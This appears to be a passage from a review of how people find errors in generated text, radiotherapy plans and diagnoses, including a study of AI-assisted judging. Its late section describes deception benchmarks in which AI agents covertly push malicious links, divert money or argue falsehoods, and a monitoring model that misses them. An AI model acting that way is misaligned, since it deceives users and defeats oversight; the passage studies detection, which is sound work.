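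Screening workers does not remove the problem. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, hired only crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task and had them mark errors in short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The researchers reviewed 108 of these marks and judged 49 (45%) correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 were on real problems but in the wrong category, and 7 could not be decided. A sample of marks made by model judges was about as accurate, with 49.5% correct.

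As with FActScore's annotators, reviewing existing marks could not reveal missed errors, but Kasner and colleagues found some indirect evidence that people had missed many, both in this task and in another on propaganda techniques. Human marks covered only about half of the text that model judges had correctly marked, even when the type of error was ignored.

Raters who highlight errors can pass over a paragraph without judging it, so they can still miss errors there. This may be less likely with LONGEVAL's method, which requires raters to label every clause, even the dull ones.

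### What people found when the errors were known

LONGEVAL also includes a small test with known errors. Krishna and colleagues took 50 clauses from human-written summaries and made them false by swapping names or adding negations. They adjusted the surrounding text so that the summary did not contradict itself, then mixed these clauses with 50 unaltered cases. Raters working clause by clause labelled 93% correctly. Even if all seven mistakes were missed errors, the raters found at least 43 of the 50 planted errors, or 86%.

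The 93% detection rate in LONGEVAL is good, far above the 30% of errors that readers caught when they judged short stories sentence by sentence from memory. But the two tasks are very different. LONGEVAL's raters had the source in front of them, and a swapped name is easier to check than a subtle distortion. Krishna and colleagues also did not test how many planted errors people would find when reading summaries whole, so the 93% cannot be attributed to splitting the summaries into parts.

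The choice of raters mattered. Before the main study, Krishna and colleagues gave a similar test to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with good records on the site. The workers labelled 62% of the clauses correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. Both groups saw one clause at a time, so showing clauses singly did little to help raters who lacked the skill or patience to search a long story.

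### Two ways to save time

In the test with planted errors, raters typically took 41 seconds per clause. At that pace, a summary with 25 clauses takes about 17 minutes. The freelancers earned roughly $15 an hour, so paying one person to check one summary would cost a little over $4. The study used three people for each summary.

Checking only some of the clauses reduces the work. Krishna and colleagues used their existing labels to simulate raters who each judged a random half of every summary. They compared the resulting ranking of the summaries with the ranking from the full check, using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89, which means that, ignoring ties, 89% to 94% of pairs kept their order. The paper's abstract gives only the 0.89 figure.

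The raters' scores spread out by 30% to 40%. For the stories, they were still closer together than whole ratings. For the biomedical articles, whole ratings agreed more closely than clause-by-clause scores when raters checked 30% of the clauses or fewer.

Checking half the clauses may be enough to rank systems, but it is a poor way to find a particular error. A reviewer who checks a random half of the paracetamol answer has a 50% chance of not looking at the eight-gram limit. If three reviewers each check their own random half, the chance that none of them looks at it falls to one in eight (0.5³), but someone still has to recognise it as an error. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial checking may work badly for summaries with few errors. They considered this a minor problem because the systems of the time made so many errors, but it becomes more serious as systems improve.

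The other way to save time is to show the rater where to look. Akhter and colleagues had found that matching evidence to each claim could help a model acting as judge when the claims were also labeled correctly. Krishna and colleagues tried a similar approach with human raters, highlighting the source passages that seemed most relevant to each clause. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them, whether they were chosen by software or by hand. Hand-picked highlights barely changed overall speed, at 40 seconds per clause, while those chosen by software slowed raters to 48 seconds.

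Highlights did help at the start. For the first five clauses of a summary, raters took 116 seconds per clause without help, 85 with the software's highlights and 60 with the hand-picked ones. By the later clauses, they knew the story well enough to find things themselves. Accuracy was already 93%, so the test also had little room to show an improvement.

Five raters who had worked with real machine-written summaries said the highlights were most useful when a summary was mostly correct and copied its source nearly word for word. When a clause was false, the source often had no passage that settled the matter, and the rater had to search the whole document before rejecting the clause. The highlights were therefore less helpful for catching errors than for confirming correct clauses.

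### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have moved further from single scores than most. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a professional translator compares the translation with the original and marks each error with a category and a severity. The score is a weighted count of the errors. In the version used by *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), a major error counts for 5 points, a minor error for 1, and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. A passage's final score is the average over its raters, and lower is better.

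Factual precision counts a trivial error as heavily as a dangerous one. MQM's weights reduce this problem, since a major error counts as much as 50 misplaced commas, but the total can still mislead. Suppose a translated leaflet changes a daily limit of 4 grams to 8 grams, which a rater would surely call a major error, and is otherwise perfect. It scores 5. A leaflet with the right dose and five slightly awkward phrases also scores 5. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell which leaflet is dangerous, though the rater's individual marks would show it.

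In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) carried out what was then the largest MQM study. Professional translators, who could see each document in full, marked errors in the output of the best systems from the 2020 evaluation run by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Crowdworkers had already scored the same systems for WMT. The ranking based on the professionals' marks differed substantially from the crowdworkers' ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowdworkers.

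Both the raters and the method differed between the two rankings, so the change can't be credited to error marking alone. In LONGEVAL, Mechanical Turk workers and professional writers used the same clause-by-clause method, and the gap between the two groups suggests that expertise alone can make a large difference. Overall scores from professionals are also a practical option. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* used MQM for its main results but overall scores from professional translators for secondary experiments, because they were cheaper and faster.

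MQM raters also agree with one another more than people giving overall scores do, though their agreement is moderate for trained professionals. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) quotes Freitag and colleagues' figures for agreement between pairs of raters, which are 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English.

In a newer method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater highlights each error, labels it major or minor without naming its category, and then scores the whole translation. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that ESA was 32% faster than MQM and that raters agreed more, both with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Raters also needed no training in MQM's categories.

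The developers then tried calculating the final score from the marked errors alone, which worked less well than using the raters' own scores. This may be because a rater can see that one error ruins a whole paragraph, while a fixed weight counts it the same as any other major error. The developers also argue that a score is more reliable when the rater has marked the errors first, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that checking for errors affects the overall score. For a reviewer, this suggests using both methods, checking the parts before judging the whole. However, the evidence is about the quality of scores, and ESA's raters might still miss errors that a stricter check of each sentence would catch.

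### How people do it now

WMT has adopted this combination. Its 2025 evaluation covered 60 systems, and professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people judged, and MQM for those two (Kocmi et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers chose difficult source texts, which were whole documents of several paragraphs. They first released a ranking based on automatic metrics, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that this ranking might favour systems that use a metric to choose among several translations they generate. The organisers planned to replace it with the human ranking, which they considered more reliable.

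WMT is changing its method again for 2026. The organiser Tom Kocmi announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* (2026) that people would evaluate every system, without automatic metrics first eliminating some, and that a new "contrastive" protocol was in preparation. In evaluation, "contrastive" usually means that raters compare several outputs for the same input. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the resulting paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Kocmi (2026) explained in *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites* that annotators will also see the same instructions as the translation systems, so they won't have to guess what a system was supposed to do.

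Outside translation, practice is much less settled. Krishna and colleagues surveyed research on long summaries published between 2018 and 2022 and found 37 papers in which people judged summaries whole and six in which they judged smaller units. A broader survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on all kinds of longer machine-written text except translations and code. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of them, comparisons between two outputs in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and numerical scores in 21%. A yes-or-no judgement can apply to a whole text or to one claim, so these figures don't show how common part-by-part judging has become.

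Human evaluation is also becoming less common in papers on longer generated text. Mei and colleagues, who used language models to help with the count, found that the share of these papers using it fell from about 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Half of the 284 papers they read by hand used model judges, and researchers increasingly collect human ratings to test such judges. Any errors the human raters miss are then also missing from the standard for the judges.

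Most of these papers give readers little basis for estimating how many errors the raters missed. They typically use three raters, and only 46% report how much their raters agreed. About half include the guidelines their raters followed. Only 6% describe filtering out poor-quality ratings, through attention checks or similar methods. Many studies recruit experts or students, who may need less screening than crowdworkers. But three quarters of Schmidtová and colleagues' workers failed simple checks, and the researchers would not have known this without including them.

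## A checklist for reviewing automatically generated radiotherapy plans

LONGEVAL's small test with planted errors had no comparison group that read the summaries whole. Medical physicists have run a fuller experiment, in which reviewers looked for planted errors in software-generated cancer treatment plans both with and without a checklist. The reviewers knew from their profession what a faulty plan looks like, and the researchers offered them training on the errors this software can make. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether a checklist helps people find errors they already understand.

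### What a treatment plan contains

About half of all cancer patients receive radiotherapy. To plan the treatment, staff take a CT scan, outline the tumour and nearby organs on it, and work out how to aim the radiation so that the tumour receives the prescribed dose and healthy organs receive as little as possible. The plan consists of these outlines, the machine settings and the calculated dose throughout the body. A medical physicist reviews it before treatment starts.

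The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center, draws the outlines and calculates the plan automatically. According to MD Anderson's *Radiation Planning Assistant* (2024), the clinic only has to review the plan and sometimes make minor changes. But staff who no longer build plans by hand have fewer chances to notice a mistake before the final review, so more depends on that review.

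Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, planted five kinds of error in plans made by this tool:

- Wrong laterality: the plan treats the wrong side of the body.
- Unidentified isocentre: the software has failed to locate the point at which the beams are aimed.
- Misplaced reference point: a marker that can set one edge of the treated area is in the wrong position.
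- Wrong dose normalisation: the whole dose is scaled too high or too low.
- Wrong target coverage: the treated region does not match the one the doctor prescribed.

### How the researchers wrote and tested the checklist

Nealon and colleagues started their 90-item checklist from professional guidelines for reviewing plans, then added items from a failure mode and effects analysis of the tool. In this kind of analysis, a team lists everything that could go wrong and scores each failure for how often it is likely to happen, how serious it would be and how likely it is to go undetected. The three scores are multiplied to give a priority number. A wrongly identified isocentre, for example, scored 3 for frequency, 9 for severity and 3 for detection, giving 81. An earlier analysis of the tool, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, found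 68 possible failures in planning just one type of cervical cancer treatment.

Eight physicists from MD Anderson, all with at least two years of clinical experience, each reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained an error. After a two-week break, they used the checklist to review ten new plans with a similar mix of errors. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. A difference this large would be unlikely if the checklist had no effect (reported p = 0.02).

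Nealon and colleagues then cut the checklist to 18 items and tested it with 14 senior medical physics residents. Each resident reviewed ten plans once, five of which contained errors. The eight residents who worked without the checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%), while the six who had it found 21 of 30 (70%). This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The physicists' result without the checklist is typical of the profession. Nealon and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which physicists' plan reviews caught 63% and 67% of errors. In one of them, the physicists' reviews and other checks, including reviews by doctors and therapists, together caught 97% of errors before they affected the patient.

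Both groups without a checklist were still checking plans part by part. A physicist's ordinary review already covers patient details, dose, machine settings and much else, and professional guidelines recommend what to include. The experiment therefore compared this ordinary review with one that also listed the likely failures of this software. It didn't measure how much worse the physicists would have done if they had looked through each plan and given it a single rating.

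### Where the extra detections came from

Nealon and colleagues report separate detection rates for some of the errors. If each set of ten plans contained one error of each kind, as their description suggests, the rates convert to the following counts.

| Reviewers and planted errors | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists: wrong dose normalisation | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Physicists: wrong target coverage | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
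| Physicists: the other three errors together | 21 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Residents: wrong target coverage | 0 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Residents: the other four errors together | 21 of 32 | 20 of 24 |

On these figures, the physicists found eight more errors with the checklist, and the entire gain came from dose normalisation and target coverage. They found most of the other errors without it, and using it did not change how many of those they found. Errors involving the isocentre and the reference point were among the easiest to find in both studies, which Nealon and colleagues attribute to the clear report that the tool produces with each plan.

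Dose normalisation is probably the clearest case of a checklist helping people who already understand an error. Experienced physicists know that a dose can be scaled wrongly and how to check it, yet six of the eight missed the error in their normal review, compared with two when they used the checklist. Most likely, the checklist made them check something they would otherwise have skipped, though the counts alone can't rule out that they had looked in their normal review and not recognised the error.

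With the checklist, all eight physicists found the target coverage error, but only one of the six residents did. Nealon and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because target regions based on lymph nodes are hard to outline by eye. The residents surely knew what wrong coverage meant, but a checklist item can only remind a reviewer to compare the treated region with the prescription. The reviewer still has to see where the region should end, which the physicists could do.

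The comparison is rough because the groups used different versions of the checklist and the residents reported spending less time on each plan. The 17% who found the error with the checklist also represents only one person. Still, the pattern agrees with LONGEVAL, where showing crowdworkers one clause at a time did little to make up for a lack of skill.

### How far to trust the gain

Every physicist reviewed plans first without the checklist and then with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement. By the second round, each had seen ten of the tool's plans and reports. They did not learn the answers until both rounds were over, which limits the effect of practice, but the second set of plans may also have been easier. If practice alone had produced the gain, one might expect them to improve on the other three errors too, but they had missed those only three times out of 24,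 which left little room to improve.

The residents' study avoided this problem by randomly assigning each person to one condition. However, some residents in the checklist group dropped out, and they may have been the less careful ones. If two dropped out and each would have found only one error, the checklist group's total would have been 23 of 40, or 58%, hardly better than the 53% found without a checklist.

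The residents' results also contain a discrepancy. Nealon and colleagues report that those without the checklist found an average of 2.9 errors each, but 21 errors among eight people is an average of 2.6. An average of 2.9 would mean 23 errors, or 58%, and would reduce the gain from 17.5 to 12.5 percentage points. The count of 21 is probably correct. The team's conference abstract, *The Development and Validation of a Physics Safety Checklist* (2022), gives the rate as 52.5%, which is exactly 21 in 40. With the published standard deviations, an ordinary two-sided t-test also gives a p-value of about 0.08 for an average of 2.6, which matches the reported value, and about 0.2 for 2.9.

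A more serious limitation is that the checklist and the planted errors came from the same failure analysis. Nealon and colleagues wrote the checklist to cover the failures that the analysis had identified, and they planted errors that it had rated as high-risk. This is sensible for a clinic, which wants its checklist to cover the most dangerous known failures, but it means that the experiment tested the checklist only on kinds of error that Nealon and colleagues had foreseen.

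Half of the plans contained an error, far more than a physicist would expect in a normal week. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh found that people notice more distortions in trivia questions when distortions are common, so detection rates may be lower in a clinic. Nealon and colleagues also don't report how often reviewers in either group flagged correct plans, so some of the extra detections may have come with more false alarms.

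Only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the residents who answered said they had gone through all the relevant training material. The training videos explained which errors could occur and how to detect them, so the checklist may have partly replaced instruction that people had skipped. Nealon and colleagues expect that detection would have been higher if everyone had completed the training. Full training might also have reduced the gap between reviewers with and without the checklist, but the study did not compare trained and untrained reviewers.

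### From 90 items to 18

Four in five of the physicists who gave feedback thought the 90-item checklist was too long. They also complained that it repeated much of their normal review. The 18-item version focuses on the tool's output and keeps every item about failures of automatic planning. Clinics are meant to use it alongside the standard review, so total checking falls much less than the number of items does.

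The gain was 20 percentage points with the long list and 17.5 with the short one. Both gains are encouraging, but they don't show that the lists work equally well, because physicists used one and residents the other. A direct comparison would require testing both lists with reviewers who have the same experience.

In both studies, everyone surveyed said that the checklist had not changed the overall length of the review, and 83% said that a plan took them less than 30 minutes with or without it, though nobody timed them. This is hard to reconcile with the complaints about the 90-item version. Going through 90 items in half an hour leaves 20 seconds for each, so the physicists may have ticked off many items that they had already checked, or read some of them only briefly. The survey also seems to have missed some of the eight physicists, since neither 80% nor 60% of eight is a whole number.

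Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, found signs that using a checklist can leave too little time for later cases. They taught 48 medical students a checklist of general prompts, such as "what else could be wrong with the patient?", and compared them with 40 students without it. Both groups had 30 minutes for ten cases. The students with the checklist did no better overall. They scored higher on the first five cases, with a median of 9.15 out of 15 against 8.18, but not on the last five, with 9.58 against 9.81. Some said they had spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest. The researchers split the results this way only after thinking about time pressure, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

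### When reviewers look but cannot judge

Four years after the checklist study, much of the same team tested what physicists notice in fully automated prostate plans when they have no special checklist. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five physicists 20 plans, five of which contained a wrong prescription, a wrong safety margin or both. The safety margin is extra tissue that staff treat around the target in case the target moves or the patient lies slightly differently. In the faulty plans it was 3 millimetres on every side, instead of 4 at the back and 6 elsewhere. These plans would have given the correct target too little radiation.

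Two of the five physicists never commented on the margins, so they missed all four margin errors. The other three found all four but also objected to many correct margins, wrongly flagging 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct plans. Some had measured the margins by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions. One had recreated them in other software, which draws them slightly differently. Wrong prescriptions were easier to catch, and nobody flagged a correct one. Court and colleagues put the detection rate for wrong prescriptions at 80%, but their counts for the two rounds (four of five physicists, then three of five) suggest a rate nearer 70%.

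A checklist item reading "Check the safety margin" would probably have prompted the two physicists who had said nothing about margins to check them. One of them began flagging margin problems in a later round, after the subject had come up. But the other three were already checking margins, and 31 of their 48 verdicts on correct plans were false alarms. Having more people make an unreliable measurement will raise the detection rate but also produce many more false alarms. Drawing a reference outline 5 millimetres outside the target on each plan did not help the physicists tell right margins from wrong ones.

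Court and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a checklist of high-risk items, but they rank default margins and on-screen warnings above it. Both would take effect when the user enters the margin, before the plan exists. They also recommend software that checks margins automatically. Similar software already checks simpler details. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, describe programs that verify large numbers of plan settings in seconds and leave physicists the items that require more skill. As clinics automate the easy items, the human checklist will consist increasingly of items like target coverage, which a reviewer needs more than a reminder to settle.

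A reviewer can spot an error and still fail to record it on the checklist. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) watched five radiation therapists review CT scans for the planning tool, which requires answers to six yes-or-no questions about each scan and blocks the scan if any answer is "no". Four therapists caught and rejected all three faulty scans. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but then approved all the scans, apparently because of distractions. Because this therapist never entered the failures, the blocking rule gave no protection.

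In the same tests, residents compared each patient's prescription with an order form for the tool, and two of the first four missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes. They said that the form packed the information too tightly. The developers rearranged it to make the error easier to see, without adding any items to check, and five new residents found every error. With groups this small, the improvement could be luck.

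### Findings that are on the list and findings that are not

Two experiments on diagnosis show more clearly how a checklist affects a search. People examined patients or X-rays, not AI outputs, but the researchers knew the right answers and assigned participants at random.

Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 40 students a short lecture on the abnormalities they might see, then 18 chest X-rays to examine. Half of the students had a checklist of body regions, common pitfalls and frequently missed diagnoses. On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and students without it found 41.9%. These images contained 37 abnormalities in total, so the checklist helped each student find about three more on average. On the three images with a single abnormality, the figures were 27.5% and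 25.0%, and the difference was not significant.

This result would be expected if a checklist mainly keeps people searching after they find something. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality makes a second easier to miss. A reviewer who has just caught a wrong date in an AI answer may likewise relax and miss a wrong dose. However, three images are too few to show that a checklist is useless when there is only one thing to find. The students also usually called the two normal X-rays abnormal, with or without the checklist, so it did not solve the problem of false alarms.

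Seven of the 20 students who used the checklist thought it was incomplete and could mislead. An item about rib fractures, for example, might make someone forget that ribs can have other problems. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested this danger in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Ninety medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, with a warning that the right one might be missing. The list included the right diagnosis for three of the patients but not for the other three.

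| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| List with the right answer | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List without the right answer | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

The fall from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is more troubling, because students who used an incomplete list did no better than those with no list but were more confident. They also took almost 50% longer. A fourth group, which had to write down its own possible diagnoses without a list, got 53% right, not significantly more than the students who had no list.

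Taking these figures at face value, we can work out how complete a list must be to pay off. Let p be the share of cases in which the right answer is on the list. The list improves average accuracy when

0.75p + 0.43(1 − p) > 0.49

which is true if p is above about 0.19. A list that covers one case in five would therefore break even, and one that covers half would raise average accuracy to 59%. So an incomplete list can still be well worth having. The cost falls on the cases it leaves out, which are likely to be the unusual ones, and the reviewer gets no warning that she is facing one.

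The physicists' checklist was tested only on errors that its items covered, because the items came from the same analysis that supplied the errors. This is equivalent to the favourable condition in the student study, where the right diagnosis was on the list. Even then, students wrote it down as a possibility in 89% of cases but chose it in only 75%. To find out how the physicists' checklist affects the detection of unforeseen errors, researchers would have to plant some that no item covers.

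### Clinicians checking AI-written text

Researchers have only begun to test comparable aids for the text that AI systems write in hospitals. Without such aids, doctors often fail to correct errors in AI drafts. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Depending on the draft, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with the problem adequately, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

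Some hospitals are starting to ask for itemised checks. Under the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating doctor fills in a form for every AI-written discharge document and records errors under seven headings, including wrong facts, omissions and contradictions. Because the study is observational, it can't show whether doctors find more errors with the form than without it.

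*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews with and without an aid, though the aid was a set of flags from a model judge, not a fixed checklist. CARE marks sentences in a medical summary that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that seem important but may be missing from the summary. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians, either the clinician or the flags picked up 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians working alone. Reviews with the flags took no longer than reviews without them.

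With the flags, the clinicians themselves found only 60.3% of the omissions, up from 50.4% without them, and the increase was not statistically significant. The software had marked another 19% of the omissions, which the clinicians did not report. Only three clinicians took part, all co-authors of the paper, so reviewers with less interest in the tool might use the flags even less. For long sets of hospital notes, CARE also marked an average of 236 source sentences per patient, about two thirds of the text, which is too many to direct anyone's attention.

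## Human raters answering sub-questions about facts and about deception

CARE marked sentences for clinicians to judge. A model can also do part of the judging by breaking a question into smaller ones, answering most of them and passing only the doubtful ones to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, on tasks ranging from looking up facts to spotting a deceptive AI system.

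The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources and recruited people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. In the first condition, 420 people answered without help from the researchers' model, although they could search the web and consult other AI tools. In the second, 46 people saw the two answers the model rated most likely, each with a short explanation. In the third, 59 people received sub-questions. Most had experience evaluating AI outputs, but they were not experts in the subjects.

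### How the model and the person shared the work

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each item into sub-questions, nearly nine on average. It then answered each one and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. A person had to answer the sub-questions where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could also correct the model's other answers. The model then combined all the answers into one answer to the original question.

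Splitting into sub-questions suits a question such as "Who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born?" The sub-questions are what year she was born and who won that year's election, and a person can look up either without thinking about the other.

Xu and colleagues used the two kinds of help only on the 191 items where the model was least confident. They used some of these items to calibrate the confidence scores and reported results for the other 122. Several people answered each item, and the table shows how often the majority answer was correct.

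| Source of items | Items | Unaided people | People shown two answers | People given sub-questions | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up and combine) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
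| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Sub-questions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but these gains amount to only two, four and two items. Even the gain on QuALITY could be luck. If four items improved and none got worse, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × 0.5⁴, or one in eight, assuming sub-questions made no difference and each changed item was equally likely to improve or get worse. Counting each person's answer separately gives a larger gain on FACTS Search, from 31.7% to 49.2%, but overall accuracy still falls slightly, from 28.4% to 26.3%.

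On the deception items, the answers produced with sub-questions were all wrong. The paper's introduction reports this as a change of zero percentage points, but zero was the accuracy, not the change. Accuracy was lower than that of unaided people by 57 points on Hidden Agenda, 17 on SHADE-Arena and 100 on Web of Lies. Nine items went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If sub-questions made no difference, a split this uneven in either direction would occur about 0.4% of the time (2 × 0.5⁹). The loss on deception is therefore better established than any of the gains, although it rests on only 17 items.

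### Sub-questions about gardening

In all three deception datasets, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a friendly AI tutor may secretly try to get someone to click a link, run code or find an email address. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary job, such as managing accounts, and may carry out a harmful task on the side. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for false answers to factual questions. About a third of the transcripts contained no successful deception.

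One Hidden Agenda tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the item into ten sub-questions on topics like removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and deterring cats. In a SHADE-Arena item, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 sub-questions about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered them all confidently and passed none to a person. None of the sub-questions in either item was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

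Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini split up the topic of the conversation and dropped the question of whether the AI was deceiving anyone. If so, the splitting itself created a skipped error, because none of the sub-questions covered deception. A person could answer every question about weeds correctly without learning anything about the link. The radiotherapy checklist instead split up the standard that a plan had to meet, so each item covered a possible fault.

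The model's answers to a direct question support this explanation. When asked whether the behaviour was suspicious, it was right on 14 of the 17 items. It could usually recognise the deception in these transcripts, so the failure must have come from splitting the items or combining the answers.

The explanation fits Web of Lies less well. In Xu and colleagues' example, the sub-questions checked the false claim that the assistant was promoting. The two sub-questions passed to a person were about sources and other possible motives. Someone who learned that the assistant was defending a falsehood would have good reason to call it suspicious, yet the final answers were wrong on all four Web of Lies items. These errors may have arisen when the model combined the answers to the sub-questions.

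A score of zero is also strange for a yes-or-no question, since guessing would get about half right. A model that always answered "not suspicious" would be right about the honest transcripts. Perhaps the 17 items included no honest transcripts, or perhaps the model's final answers were about gardening and accounts instead of yes or no. Xu and colleagues found their explanation by reading the sub-questions after they had the results, and they have not yet tested whether different sub-questions would do better.

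Sending people the sub-questions the model was unsure about could not have corrected the judgments on these items either, because a person can't correct an oversight if the model is confident in every answer and no sub-question addresses what was missed. Across the full deception datasets, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The 0.8 confidence threshold sent people only 4% of the sub-questions from Hidden Agenda and 2% from SHADE-Arena.

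People are particularly useful for spotting deception. Of the 952 items in the full test set, unaided people were right and the model wrong on 85. Deception items made up 28 of those 85, or a third, but less than a fifth of the test set. On Hidden Agenda, people noticed when an AI was steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model was better at detecting technical threats such as suspicious links.

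Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write questions about behaviour, such as whether the assistant's actions in one section fit its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. This might work better for deception that builds up over several turns, even when each statement is true, because people would still see how the parts fit together.

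### How much of the effect came from splitting?

A person who received sub-questions got several kinds of help at once. The model had generated the sub-questions, answered most of them and combined the answers. To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers would need at least two more conditions, which Xu and colleagues did not test. In one, the model would split and recombine each item without any person involved. In the other, people would answer all the sub-questions and reach the final verdict themselves.

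QuALITY had the largest gain, but people answered only 0.5% of its sub-questions, and the final score of 10 out of 16 was the same as the model achieved alone. Xu and colleagues say the sub-questions directed people's attention to the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that people contributed very little and the model's reading of the story replaced theirs.

On Humanity's Last Exam, people who answered sub-questions got two questions right, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. Unaided people and the model alone got none right. Xu and colleagues say that no other condition scored above zero, but their results show that people who saw two suggested answers also got two right. This dataset therefore gives no sign that sub-questions work better than this simpler kind of help.

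FACTS Search provides the best evidence for splitting. People answered almost half of its sub-questions, and the combined result was better than unaided people or the model alone. Its questions break into separate lookups, which people can do with a search engine. Even so, the advantage over unaided people was only two items.

The worst result outside the deception datasets was on GPQA Diamond, where the number of correct answers fell from six to one. Most of these questions require a chemist or physicist to weigh several constraints together. On some, the model answered every sub-question with a confidence of at least 0.9 and still reached the wrong conclusion. The unaided score may also have been slightly too high, because the correct answer was always the first option, and people chose the first option 38% of the time on these questions, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions.

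In some BIG-Bench logic puzzles, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic but wrote no sub-question for solving the puzzle. A person could confirm that all the translations were right without checking the step that determined the answer.

All these results come from items that were hard for the model. Its accuracy was 38% on these items, compared with 69% on the full test set, and the accuracy of unaided people was 35%, compared with 50%. The results therefore can't show how sub-questions would work on ordinary outputs, which contain many easy parts and perhaps one error.

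### Seeing the model's answer

People can also follow the model when they should not, which researchers call over-reliance. In Xu and colleagues' second condition, seeing two suggested answers raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the model answered correctly. On items it answered wrongly, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

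Sub-questions showed no such difference. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not having seen the model's answers, but they describe an interface that displayed the model's answer and confidence beside each sub-question. People may have relied on the model less for some other reason, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study led by one of the same researchers, varied what people saw much more systematically. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by trained fact-checkers. A model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and explained its verdict on each claim. It rated a sentence accurate only if it had judged every claim accurate.

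For instance, given a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, the model listed the claims that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant share of what people need each day. It quoted one source that put adults' daily need at 40 milligrams and another that put the vitamin C content of strawberries at 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams. It then explained how these figures supported the claims and called both accurate.

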